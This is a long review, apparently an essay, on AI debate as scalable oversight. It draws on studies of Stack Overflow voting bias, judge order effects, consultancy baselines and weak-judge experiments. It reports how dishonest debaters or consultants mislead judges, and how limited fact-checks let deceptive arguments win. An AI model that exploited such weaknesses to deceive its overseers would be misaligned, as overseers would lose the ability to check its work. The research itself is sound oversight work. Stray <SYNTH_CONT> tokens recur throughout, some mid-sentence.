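Debate removes several of these obstacles. Unlike a commenter, the opponent earns a reward for exposing mistakes. The judge also sees the criticism before giving a verdict, whereas a Stack Overflow reader may vote for an answer years before anyone finds the flaw. Even then, the answerer can ignore the comment that reports it.

Commenters on Stack Overflow gain no points by inventing flaws, so readers can give their objections some weight. A judge lacks that reason to trust a debater's objections, because a debater assigned to attack a correct answer can win by inventing a flaw. Elasky and colleagues' format reduces this incentive by letting the critic agree with a correct solution, although a critic rewarded for changing the judge's mind could still prefer to object.

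Debate should therefore help most with mistakes that a rival answerer on a question site could find but has little reason to point out. It should help less if the judge cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one. AI systems that can choose their questions will probably come to favour those that are quick and easy to win, so developers would have to assign the hard ones.

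## How answer order and early votes affect the result

On Stack Overflow, the first answer to a question usually does best. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), an analysis of the site's records up to 2011, found in a random sample that askers accepted about 65 percent of first answers but only 20 percent of fourth answers. Part of that drop occurs because a fourth answer always has at least three competing answers, while a first answer may have none. Still, arrival order predicted acceptance better than an answer's length or whether it contained code. The time an answerer took did not predict acceptance on its own, so arriving before other answers mattered more than answering quickly.

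Early answers could succeed for three reasons. They may be better, since users who answer quickly tend to have high reputations. They also have more time to collect votes, and they may appear higher on the page, where readers are more likely to choose them.

If early answers score higher because they are better, their scores reflect quality. If they have only had more time to collect votes, readers can adjust for their age. But if answers get more votes because they appear near the top, and the site ranks answers by votes, a small early lead can keep an answer at the top whatever its quality.

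### Answers posted minutes apart

Stack Overflow users call the race to answer first the "Fastest Gun in the West" problem. In *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?*, Ericson (2014) measured the advantage of answering first on questions with exactly two answers, neither of which had a negative score. When the answers arrived between one and five minutes apart, the first scored on average 0.43 votes higher than the second, or about 4 reputation points.

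Answers collect votes over several years, so a head start of a few minutes gives the first answer almost no extra time. The gap in votes between first and second answers must therefore come mainly from quality or from what happened in the first minutes on the page. Ericson assumed that first answers were no better than second ones, but conceded that good programmers may also type faster and remember more. If so, his estimate of the advantage of being first is too high.

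The average lead was only slightly larger, at 0.47 votes, when Ericson included answers regardless of how far apart they were posted. On pages with a thousand views or fewer, it was 0.35. Ericson concluded that a better answer should usually be able to overcome a lead of half a vote. That is reasonable for a typical page, but an average of half a vote can include much larger leads on the popular pages that most readers see.

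Late answers sometimes outscore earlier ones. In *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, about one question in ten received an answer more than 30 days after the asker posted it, and the late answers outscored the earlier ones on 13 percent of those questions. On one iPhone programming question, somebody posted a fuller answer with sample code almost a year later, and it overtook the accepted answer. There were only three older answers, two of them very brief, so readers could see the new one without scrolling far.

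### What voters and askers respond to

In their study of 250 communities, Burghardt and colleagues modelled which answers people voted for or accepted. They used 12 features of each answer, including its age, its score, its author's reputation and how easy it was to read. The answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question mattered most. Age and order of arrival mattered little once the model included the other features, which suggests that early answers benefit more from their position than from their age.

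Voters preferred answers that were long compared with neighbouring answers, but word count itself had a slightly negative effect. This is hard to explain if voters valued detail for its own sake, because a higher word count should then have helped. Burghardt and colleagues suspect that a relatively long answer attracts attention because it fills more of the screen.

Position and word share became better predictors as the number of answers grew from 2 to 20. The researchers attribute this to people using shortcuts instead of reading every answer when there are many. People who vote on pages with many answers may also differ from other voters, since they tend to arrive later. Askers relied on both features more than voters did, perhaps because voters need some reputation before they can vote and so have more experience.

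Voters also tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, and they favoured it more strongly after the asker had accepted it, especially when there were many answers. The text had not suddenly improved, so the green tick probably attracted votes. But acceptance also moved the answer to the top of the page. The model included page position as a separate feature, but the effects of the tick and the top position are hard to separate when both arrive together.

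These results come from observational data, and Burghardt and colleagues acknowledged that they could not completely separate the effect of voters' shortcuts from the effect of answer quality. If voters have any judgement, sorting by score puts good answers near the top, so position and votes would be strongly linked even if everyone read carefully.

### A change in how the site broke ties

Until August 2009, Stack Exchange showed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and then it switched to a random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) used this switch as a natural experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*. They compared about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the switch with 2.8 million from after it. They kept only votes for one of two tied answers on questions with no accepted answer, so neither a difference in score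 nor an acceptance mark could explain the choice.

The older of two tied answers was up to 30 percent more likely to get the vote when the site always put it first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older answer received about 45 percent of the votes when it was always first and 35 percent when the order was random. The 35 percent averages the cases where it appeared above the other tied answer and those where it appeared below, so its share when below must have been about 25 percent. Moving up past that one answer therefore nearly doubled its share of the votes.

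On these crowded pages, the newer answer got most of the votes even when it was listed second. An answer that reaches the same score as an older one in less time is probably better or more up to date, so voters seem to have responded to quality as well as position.

The natural experiment has some weaknesses. The site was only a year old when it changed the answer order in August 2009, and its users were changing, although Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman reached the same conclusions from the six months before and after the switch. An earlier study of the same switch found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled pages with few answers and pages with many. The natural experiment is still stronger evidence than the ordinary records, because the site changed the order without regard to which answer was better.

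### An experiment with invented scores

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. For each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English, workers saw either the two oldest answers or the eight oldest and picked the one they thought was most correct.

The researchers showed 270 workers the answers in random order without scores. Another 228 workers saw the answers sorted by a score displayed beside each one, and were told that the score was the number of people who had chosen that answer before. The researchers had actually made up the scores at random for each worker. In both groups, an answer's position was therefore unrelated to its quality.

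Workers who saw eight answers without scores favoured those near the top. Those who saw only two favoured the second, a preference the researchers could not explain. When scores were visible, workers favoured answers nearer the top in both cases, choosing the first of two 58 percent of the time and one of the top four out of eight 68 percent of the time.

The size of an answer's score made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for its position. Showing scores seems mainly to have made position matter more. Workers may have trusted the top answer because they believed other people had put it there. When they could see scores, they moved the mouse over the lower answers about 5 percent less often.

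The scores always ran from highest to lowest, so the experiment did not test what happens when the top answer has the lower score. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman reported that scores alone also had little effect in early results from experiments where the scores were in a different order from the answers.

The researchers then compared the workers with real voters. On pages with two answers in Stack Exchange's non-technical communities, the top answer's share of 790,000 votes was almost exactly the same as in the experiment. Since position was unrelated to quality in the experiment, they suggested that real votes also depend more on position than on quality. The comparison is too weak to support that, because the workers earned 50 cents for ten questions and had less reason to read carefully than volunteers, so the same share could come from a different mix of causes. On pages with eight answers,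 real voters favoured the top answer more than the workers did, as they would if it really was better.

The workers also paid some attention to what the answers said. When the researchers averaged over the positions in which the answers appeared, the same answers were popular with both groups of workers.

### Separating early votes from quality

Good answers attract votes both early and late, so a simple comparison exaggerates how much early votes cause later ones. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to correct for this using instrumental variables.

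A standard example is the effect of college on earnings. Graduates earn more than other people, but able people are more likely to go to college and might have earned more anyway. Economists have therefore looked at how close people live to a college. Living nearby makes someone more likely to attend but should not raise their earnings in any other way. If people who live near a college earn more, attending college is the likely reason. Distance is the "instrument" because it changes the supposed cause without otherwise affecting the result.

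Dev and colleagues used the timing of answers as their instrument. An answer that arrives sooner has more time to collect early votes and reach a high position. Their calculation had two stages:

1. They predicted each answer's early votes and early position from how long after the question it arrived and whether it was first, second, third and so on.
2. They measured how well those predictions, instead of the real early votes and position, accounted for the votes that came later.

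The predictions don't use an answer's content, so they should not reflect its quality. Dev and colleagues also adjusted for the answerer's reputation. The table compares their estimates with those from an ordinary regression on three Stack Exchange sites. Early votes are the first 5 percent of votes on a question's answers.

| Site | Effect of early votes: ordinary | Effect of early votes: with instrument | Effect of position: ordinary | Effect of position: with instrument |
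|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User (computers) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

A larger number means a stronger effect, but the effects of votes and position are in different units. The ordinary method gave an estimate of the effect of early votes about twice as large as the one from the instrument. It also underestimated the effect of position on two of the three sites.

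The weak point is the assumption that an answer's timing affects later votes only through early votes and position. If early answers are better, which is one of the disputed explanations, the instrument also picks up the effect of quality. Reputation is only a rough measure of the skill that lets someone answer quickly and well. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, also object that the method cannot separate social influence from position bias.

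Position mattered in both studies, but their findings on scores differ. Dev and colleagues found that early votes have an effect of their own, while the size of the invented scores had almost none in the Mechanical Turk experiment. One possible reason is that a high score leads more Stack Exchange visitors to vote at all, which the experiment could not detect because each worker had to choose an answer. Another is that the instrument Dev and colleagues used may not have fully separated the effect of votes from that of answer quality. The experiment is more convincing on its narrow question because the scores were assigned at random.

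Dev and colleagues found that a user's badges attract votes too. They used the popularity of the questions the user had previously answered as an instrumental variable. Gold badges, the rarest, had two to three times the effect of silver and bronze ones, while the reputation score had only a small effect. Two equally good answers posted at the same time may therefore have different chances of getting votes if the users who wrote them hold different badges.

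### Planted votes and popular songs

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied social influence on another kind of site, using a randomised experiment in which they planted the first vote. If chance decides which items get a planted vote, quality cannot explain a later difference between those items and the rest. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman cite this experiment as evidence that social influence makes a crowd's choices harder to predict.

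Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an artificial music market and varied whether people could see what earlier visitors had chosen. They found that social influence affected which songs became popular, independently of the songs' own qualities. Later models of the same data suggest that a song's position in the list may have mattered much more than its visible popularity. Dev and colleagues report that another experiment, by Abeliuk and colleagues (2017), traced the unpredictability of votes to how a site orders its items.

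This resembles the result with the invented scores. Showing people what others chose does some harm, but sorting by those choices probably does more.

### How an early lead can outlast a better answer

For example, suppose a question has an early answer, A, and a better late one, B. If position had no effect, 55 percent of voters would choose B. Suppose also that the top position adds 10 percentage points to an answer's share of the votes, which is about the effect on tied answers on pages with 15 answers. B then gets 45 percent of the votes while it is below A and 65 percent once it is above.

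B would gain 10 votes on A for every 100 cast if position had no effect, so it would erase a 10-vote lead after about 100 votes. The position effect reverses this, so A gains 10 votes on B for every 100 cast, and its lead grows on average even though most voters would prefer B. B can then overtake A only through a lucky run of votes, and its chance of taking the lead permanently depends on how far behind it starts.

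| A's lead when B arrives | Chance that B ends up on top |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 1 vote | 62% |
| 3 votes | 41% |
| 10 votes | 10% |

A lead of three votes is enough to make the worse answer the likely winner. More voters do not help, because each one sees the answers in an order set by earlier votes. Their votes therefore lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

The outcome also depends on how much better B is. If 65 percent of voters preferred it when position had no effect, it would get 55 percent of votes even when shown below its rival, and would eventually overtake any lead. Position bias mainly protects answers that are slightly worse than their rivals, but it can also protect a much worse answer for a long time if the page gets few votes. At two votes a month, B would need about four years to close a ten-vote gap.

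### Remedies

Random order for tied answers helps most at the start. In the example, if A and B begin with equal scores, B ends up on top about three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds under the old rule, which put the older answer first. But the first vote breaks the tie, and the rule then has no effect until the scores are equal again.

In 2021, Stack Overflow stopped placing the accepted answer first, which removed another source of position bias. The tick that marks the accepted answer can still attract votes.

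The site has also introduced a sort that gives more weight to recent votes. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* reports that users had suggested years before that old votes should "decay". Such a sort suits programming, where answers can become obsolete, and it stops old votes from keeping an answer in its position indefinitely. However, position bias still affects the new votes. In the example, A would still get 55 of every 100 recent votes while it stayed on top, although B would need a shorter lucky run to pass it.

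Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman suggest first showing answers in random order without scores, then sorting them once enough people have voted. This would give each answer the same chance, but the first readers would have to find the good answers themselves. Dev and colleagues propose delaying all votes for a while after a question appears, so that the fastest answerers do not get a head start. They also suggest hiding scores and badges until a reader has voted, but warn that voters may then rely on something else, such as an answerer's fame outside the site.

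Another approach is to correct the votes afterwards, without changing the page. Liu and colleagues estimate how people would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same position with the same balance of earlier votes. Their model predicts each vote from the answer's quality, its position, its relative length and the share of earlier votes that were positive. They fit the model to the history of votes, then average out the effects of position and earlier votes.

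The model in effect gives more weight to votes that were harder to get. If two answers each receive three upvotes, one always while in first place and the other always while in second, the model rates the second-placed answer slightly higher, at 0.486 compared with 0.466. Votes against the majority also count for more than votes that agree with it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 Stack Exchange communities. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used two substitutes, which were the tone of the comments under each answer and how helpful GPT-4o, an AI model, rated the answer. The adjusted ranking agreed with each substitute better than the ordinary scores did in about four fifths of the communities.

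Even after the adjustment, agreement with GPT-4o's ratings was weak. It rose from 0.08 to 0.26 in the politics community and from 0.06 to 0.18 in one about the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. GPT-4o also read the comments, so the two substitutes were not independent, and neither measured whether an answer was correct. The method may measure what readers like more fairly, but it cannot reveal a security flaw that no reader noticed.

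### Order effects on debate judges

Some AI judges have favoured one side of a debate just because of the order in which the arguments appeared. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 leaned towards whichever side came second in its instructions, and that GPT-4 was also sensitive to order. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that AI judges favoured answers in certain positions. Those models are old, and newer judges may have different preferences.

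When debaters take turns, the second speaker has a further advantage. In each round they can read the first speaker's argument before writing their own, and nobody can answer their last speech. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using four AI debaters and a weaker AI judge on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Taking turns significantly favoured the second debater. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not measure how often speaking order leads a judge to the wrong answer.

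*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which human judges favoured the first speaker. Each of the 369 judges read one debate about a detective story. When the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63 percent of judges picked the culprit, compared with 41 percent when that debater spoke second. In both cases, about six judges in ten sided with the first speaker, even though the second speaker had the last word.

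That is a large difference, but the experiment used only four stories. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. The researchers also had the other debater accuse the innocent person whom earlier readers most often thought guilty, so accuracy could well fall below 50 percent on a misleading story without any order effect. To separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories, they would have to run each story in both orders.

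Speaking first can also help when debaters influence one another. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three AI systems discussed a question in turn and decided by majority vote, with no separate judge. When a strong system spoke first rather than last, it had more influence on the two weaker ones, and the group's answers were more accurate. An early speaker in such a group can sway the others before they commit to an answer, whereas a debater with an assigned side will not change its answer.

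Experimenters have two main ways to limit order effects. One is to have both sides speak at the same time, as in Elasky and colleagues' format, so that neither gets an extra chance to reply. The judge still has to read one speech first, so the other is to show the debate a second time with the speeches swapped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used both methods, and avoided turn-taking because of Carro and colleagues' result.

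Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time when the true answer comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. An experiment that always put the true answer first would make the judge look better than it is. Using both orders equally often gives an accuracy of 60 percent and shows the 20-point effect of order. Swapping stops either debater from gaining by its position, though it doesn't make the judge better at spotting the truth. It also doubles the number of verdicts needed, and a person who has already read a debate cannot judge it afresh, so human experiments need different judges for each order.

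Swapping the order of the arguments does not work when debaters take turns, because the second speaker's replies would appear before the arguments they answer. Carro and colleagues instead alternated which debater opened. Some formats allow even less freedom. For example, a critic can only respond to an existing solution, so the judge will normally see the solution first.

If these findings apply to AI debate, order should distort a debate less than it distorts a question page, because one judge's verdict does not change what the next judge sees. The advantage from order should return if debaters take turns in a fixed order, or if panel members can see each other's verdicts before they decide.

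## Debate experiments with a single judge

Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by holding debates on questions whose answers they know and counting how often the judge picks the right answer. The simplest experiments use existing AI models without further training, so no debater has practised on the judge. Even in these experiments, the results vary widely with what the judge can see and what the researchers compare debate with.

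### The early record

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments did not make the readers more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues then let only the debaters read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage with AI debaters.

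A judge who cannot see the story gains a lot from any honest quotation, so an opponent may help just by supplying missing evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues tested this on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, but results were mixed when they compared debate with a judge answering alone. When the systems chose their own side, wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debate than in consultancy.

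The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had no strong opinion about the stories beforehand. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or on ones that need much more specialised knowledge.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

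Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Over the next three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides or one copy, the consultant, argued for a single side. The judge could question the AI systems, which had source documents to cite. The judge then answered again. Each format had 448 sessions, and the consultant argued for the right side in about half of its sessions.

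| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate had its largest advantage among mainstream judges, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was only 4.7 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because a single consultant misled them so often. They gave up a correct answer in 23 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 percent of debates.

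Judges also had a better sense of their own accuracy after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always stated 50 percent confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

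Debate was less effective when judges were confident in a wrong answer. Judges who started out wrong and more than 70 percent confident corrected themselves in a third of debates and 42 percent of consultancies, though the difference was not significant.

The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, each of whom judged several claims, so the sessions are not independent. The experiment also had no control group that reconsidered each claim without AI help, and a second look alone might have raised accuracy a little. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a later experiment with one debate per person, which also found that debate made human judges more accurate and consultancy did not.

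### How often the consultant is wrong

In Rahman and colleagues' results, debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant argues for the right side. Judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right side and 37 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. With an equal mix, the average is about 60 percent, below the 70 percent that judges achieved after debates.

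Suppose instead that the consultant chose its own answers and was right 90 percent of the time. If judges reacted the same way, they would be right 79 percent of the time, more often than with debate. The two methods would tie if the consultant were right about 70 percent of the time. The calculation is rough, because a consultant that picks its own side would err mostly on the harder claims, where judges may need more help. Still, it shows why a consultant that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat.

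But overall accuracy can hide what an overseer most wants to know. An AI system might give 100 answers, 90 of them right. At the rates above, and assuming debate works equally well whichever side is true, the judge would approve the following.

| | Right answers approved (of 90) | Wrong answers approved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 76 | 6 |
| Debate | 63 | 3 |

With debate, the judge approves half as many mistakes but rejects 13 more good answers. This trade-off is poor for someone who wants quick help with everyday questions, but it may suit a developer who will train a system on the verdicts, for whom approving a mistake is the worse error.

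*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who use AI are already in a consultancy, since they decide whether to accept one model's answer. This is open consultancy, the practice debate would have to improve on, and it has proved hard to beat with human judges.

### Deferring to the AI

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues ran two such tests in *Confirmation bias*. The questions had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered them without help.

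In the first test, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each option. Those who saw a debate were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 69 percent. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, about as often as people who saw a debate and slightly more often than those who didn't.

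The main study tested AI-written research suggestions instead of debate. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes checking it online, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, and those without were right 74 percent of the time. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

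The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought only 39 percent of the suggestions on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would have pointed a non-expert towards the truth. Even with a useful suggestion, many participants lacked the knowledge or time to follow it up.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

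A judge who accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know their own can be highly accurate without providing any oversight. For example, someone who knows the answers to 40 percent of two-option questions and guesses the rest will be right 70 percent of the time. If they replace their guesses with the answers of a model that is right 75 percent of the time, they can reach 85 percent. Yet they will never catch a mistake on a question they couldn't have answered alone, and those questions will make up a larger share of the total as AI systems take on harder work.

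Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. They did not test longer debates, and the models they used are far behind current ones. Recchia has also studied debate directly with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

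### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues found that their format, in which the critic may agree with the proposer's solution, had an advantage over open consultancy, though they used AI judges. The open consultancy was the same except that it had no critic, so any difference should come from the criticism.

The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A computer could check every program against hidden tests and every puzzle answer against the correct grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge.

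The researchers did not score judges by plain accuracy, because judges in consultancy tend to approve whatever they see. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 75 percent of the time without catching a single mistake. They used a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. For either group, the calculation is:

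F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The judge who approves everything scores 86 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 43 out of 100. A judge who approves 65 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones has a macro-F1 of 73. Accuracy is 75 percent for the first judge and 80 percent for the second, so a gain in macro-F1 can be much larger than the corresponding gain in accuracy.

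| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

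Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. They consider this lower figure more reliable, so they describe the gains as 7 to 16 points.

In the three pairings where macro-F1 rose, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the judges had merely become stricter, they would also have rejected more correct solutions. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object rather than invented flaws, but these critics had no reward to gain from making false objections.

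### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could by looking at the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing the two were almost equal, so neither judge had much to learn from its critic. All the models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that could not explain why debate helped only some pairings.

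The judge also had to check the criticism instead of treating it as testimony. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but starts with zero as the largest so far. A critic says that it will fail on a list containing only −3 and −1. A judge who checks this will follow the program through that list, see that it returns zero, and reject the program. If the judge treats the criticism as testimony, they will instead decide whether the critic or the proposer sounds more believable.

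To see which of these the judges were doing, the researchers read transcripts that ended in correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |

The last two judges, which gained nothing from debate, checked the solution less when there was a critic. A critic can have this effect on a weak judge because the judge can summarise the disagreement instead of examining the solution.

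The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so this evidence does not show that both are necessary. Their critics had little to offer even a judge who checked carefully. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, but a judge who copied the critic's opinion would match it too. To test whether checking matters, researchers would need to pair a good critic with a judge who does not check. Such a judge might do well with an honest critic but very badly with one that had a reason to mislead it.

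Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. Each judge also came from the same family as its critic, so the two may overlook the same mistakes. A critic from a different family might catch errors that the judge would miss, but might also be harder for the judge to follow.

### Whether replies help

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed all later speeches, the scores of the successful pairings did not measurably change, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure for labelling answers, with one solution, one independent critique and a verdict.

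Using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems, even though it took about as much computing power as debate. The second consultant gave the judge more advocacy but did not criticise the first consultant's solution.

Independent advisers do better when they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of informing a much weaker judge. It uses expert-level questions in subjects such as science, law and medicine, keeping only the 620 cases where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right.

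| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate in which each model had to defend its first answer | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models, with no replies | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which either model could change its mind | 62.1% |

Debate seems to more than double accuracy, mostly because the two models narrowed each question's many options down to two. A judge who ignored the arguments and picked one of the two at random would be right half the time, slightly more often than the judges who read the debates. On the hardest set of questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right in only 33 to 44 percent of debates, so the arguments probably misled them.

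The separate arguments, which had as many turns as the debates but no replies, led to higher accuracy than the debates in 8 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. Together with the result from Elasky and colleagues, this suggests that a weak judge may gain nothing from a longer exchange and may lose track of it.

The discussion did best, but the two models agreed on an answer at least 96 percent of the time and the judge almost always accepted it, so the better result did not come from better oversight. Always picking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the discussion did. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were trying to find the truth. They also warn that the models can persuade each other of the same wrong answer, which a judge who accepts every agreement would never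 notice.

These results do not rule out that replies could help. In the theoretical protocols that narrow a dispute, each round leaves the judge with a smaller claim to check. But the debaters in these experiments wrote ordinary speeches, which can add claims as easily as remove them. The proposer might also need a chance to answer if critics could gain from inventing flaws.

### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

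Debate is meant for judges who are much less capable than the systems they oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 AI models as both judge and debater on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge could not see any source text.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player who leads by 400 points should win about 10 games in 11. The researchers then gave each model separate ratings for its results as a judge and as a debater, and checked how these ratings changed with general ability.

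More capable models were better judges on three of the four datasets. The debaters' strength hardly mattered, probably because a stronger model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues, however, had found that stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge's ability matters. Debate did worse than their cooperative discussion when the judge was weak, but about three points better when the judge was stronger.

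Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance that oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points if it could be done in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The estimate was 51.7 percent for debate and 9 to 14 percent for their three other tests, such as finding malicious changes hidden in code. The debate estimate is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed in half of all debates. Random guessing would almost never succeed in the other tests.

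The estimate extends a trend beyond the data. The models in the debate experiment spanned only 274 points, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. Twenty questions per dataset is also a small sample, and all these models are now old.

The findings are encouraging if the gap between debaters and judges comes only from debaters getting stronger. People will not get worse at judging as AI improves, so in that case the results suggest that human judges could continue to judge well. But people will also ask stronger systems harder questions. The experiment used the same questions for all debaters, so it could not show whether a judge could still evaluate arguments about problems far beyond its understanding.

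### Checking only part of the case

A judge who cannot check everything can often check a small part, such as one quotation or one line of code, but this can backfire if the judge chooses badly. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small forum experiment from 2026, had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate 106 questions about invented countries. Only the debaters had the page that described each country. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller one, could ask a separate model whether the page supported particular claims. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

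| Number of claims the judge could check | Same model as judge | Smaller model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Among the settings with five checks or fewer, both judges did best with none. Allowing the stronger judge a single check raised its number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 out of 318. It made no mistakes with 20 checks, but only 39 debates allowed that many.

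The stronger judge usually went wrong because a check appeared to refute the honest debater. In one case, the judge checked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anybody had disputed it, and the checking model returned "no" when the correct answer was that the text did not address the point. This is partly a fault in the experiment, although human fact-checkers can also reject a sound claim over a detail. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then accepted the rest of that debater's case.

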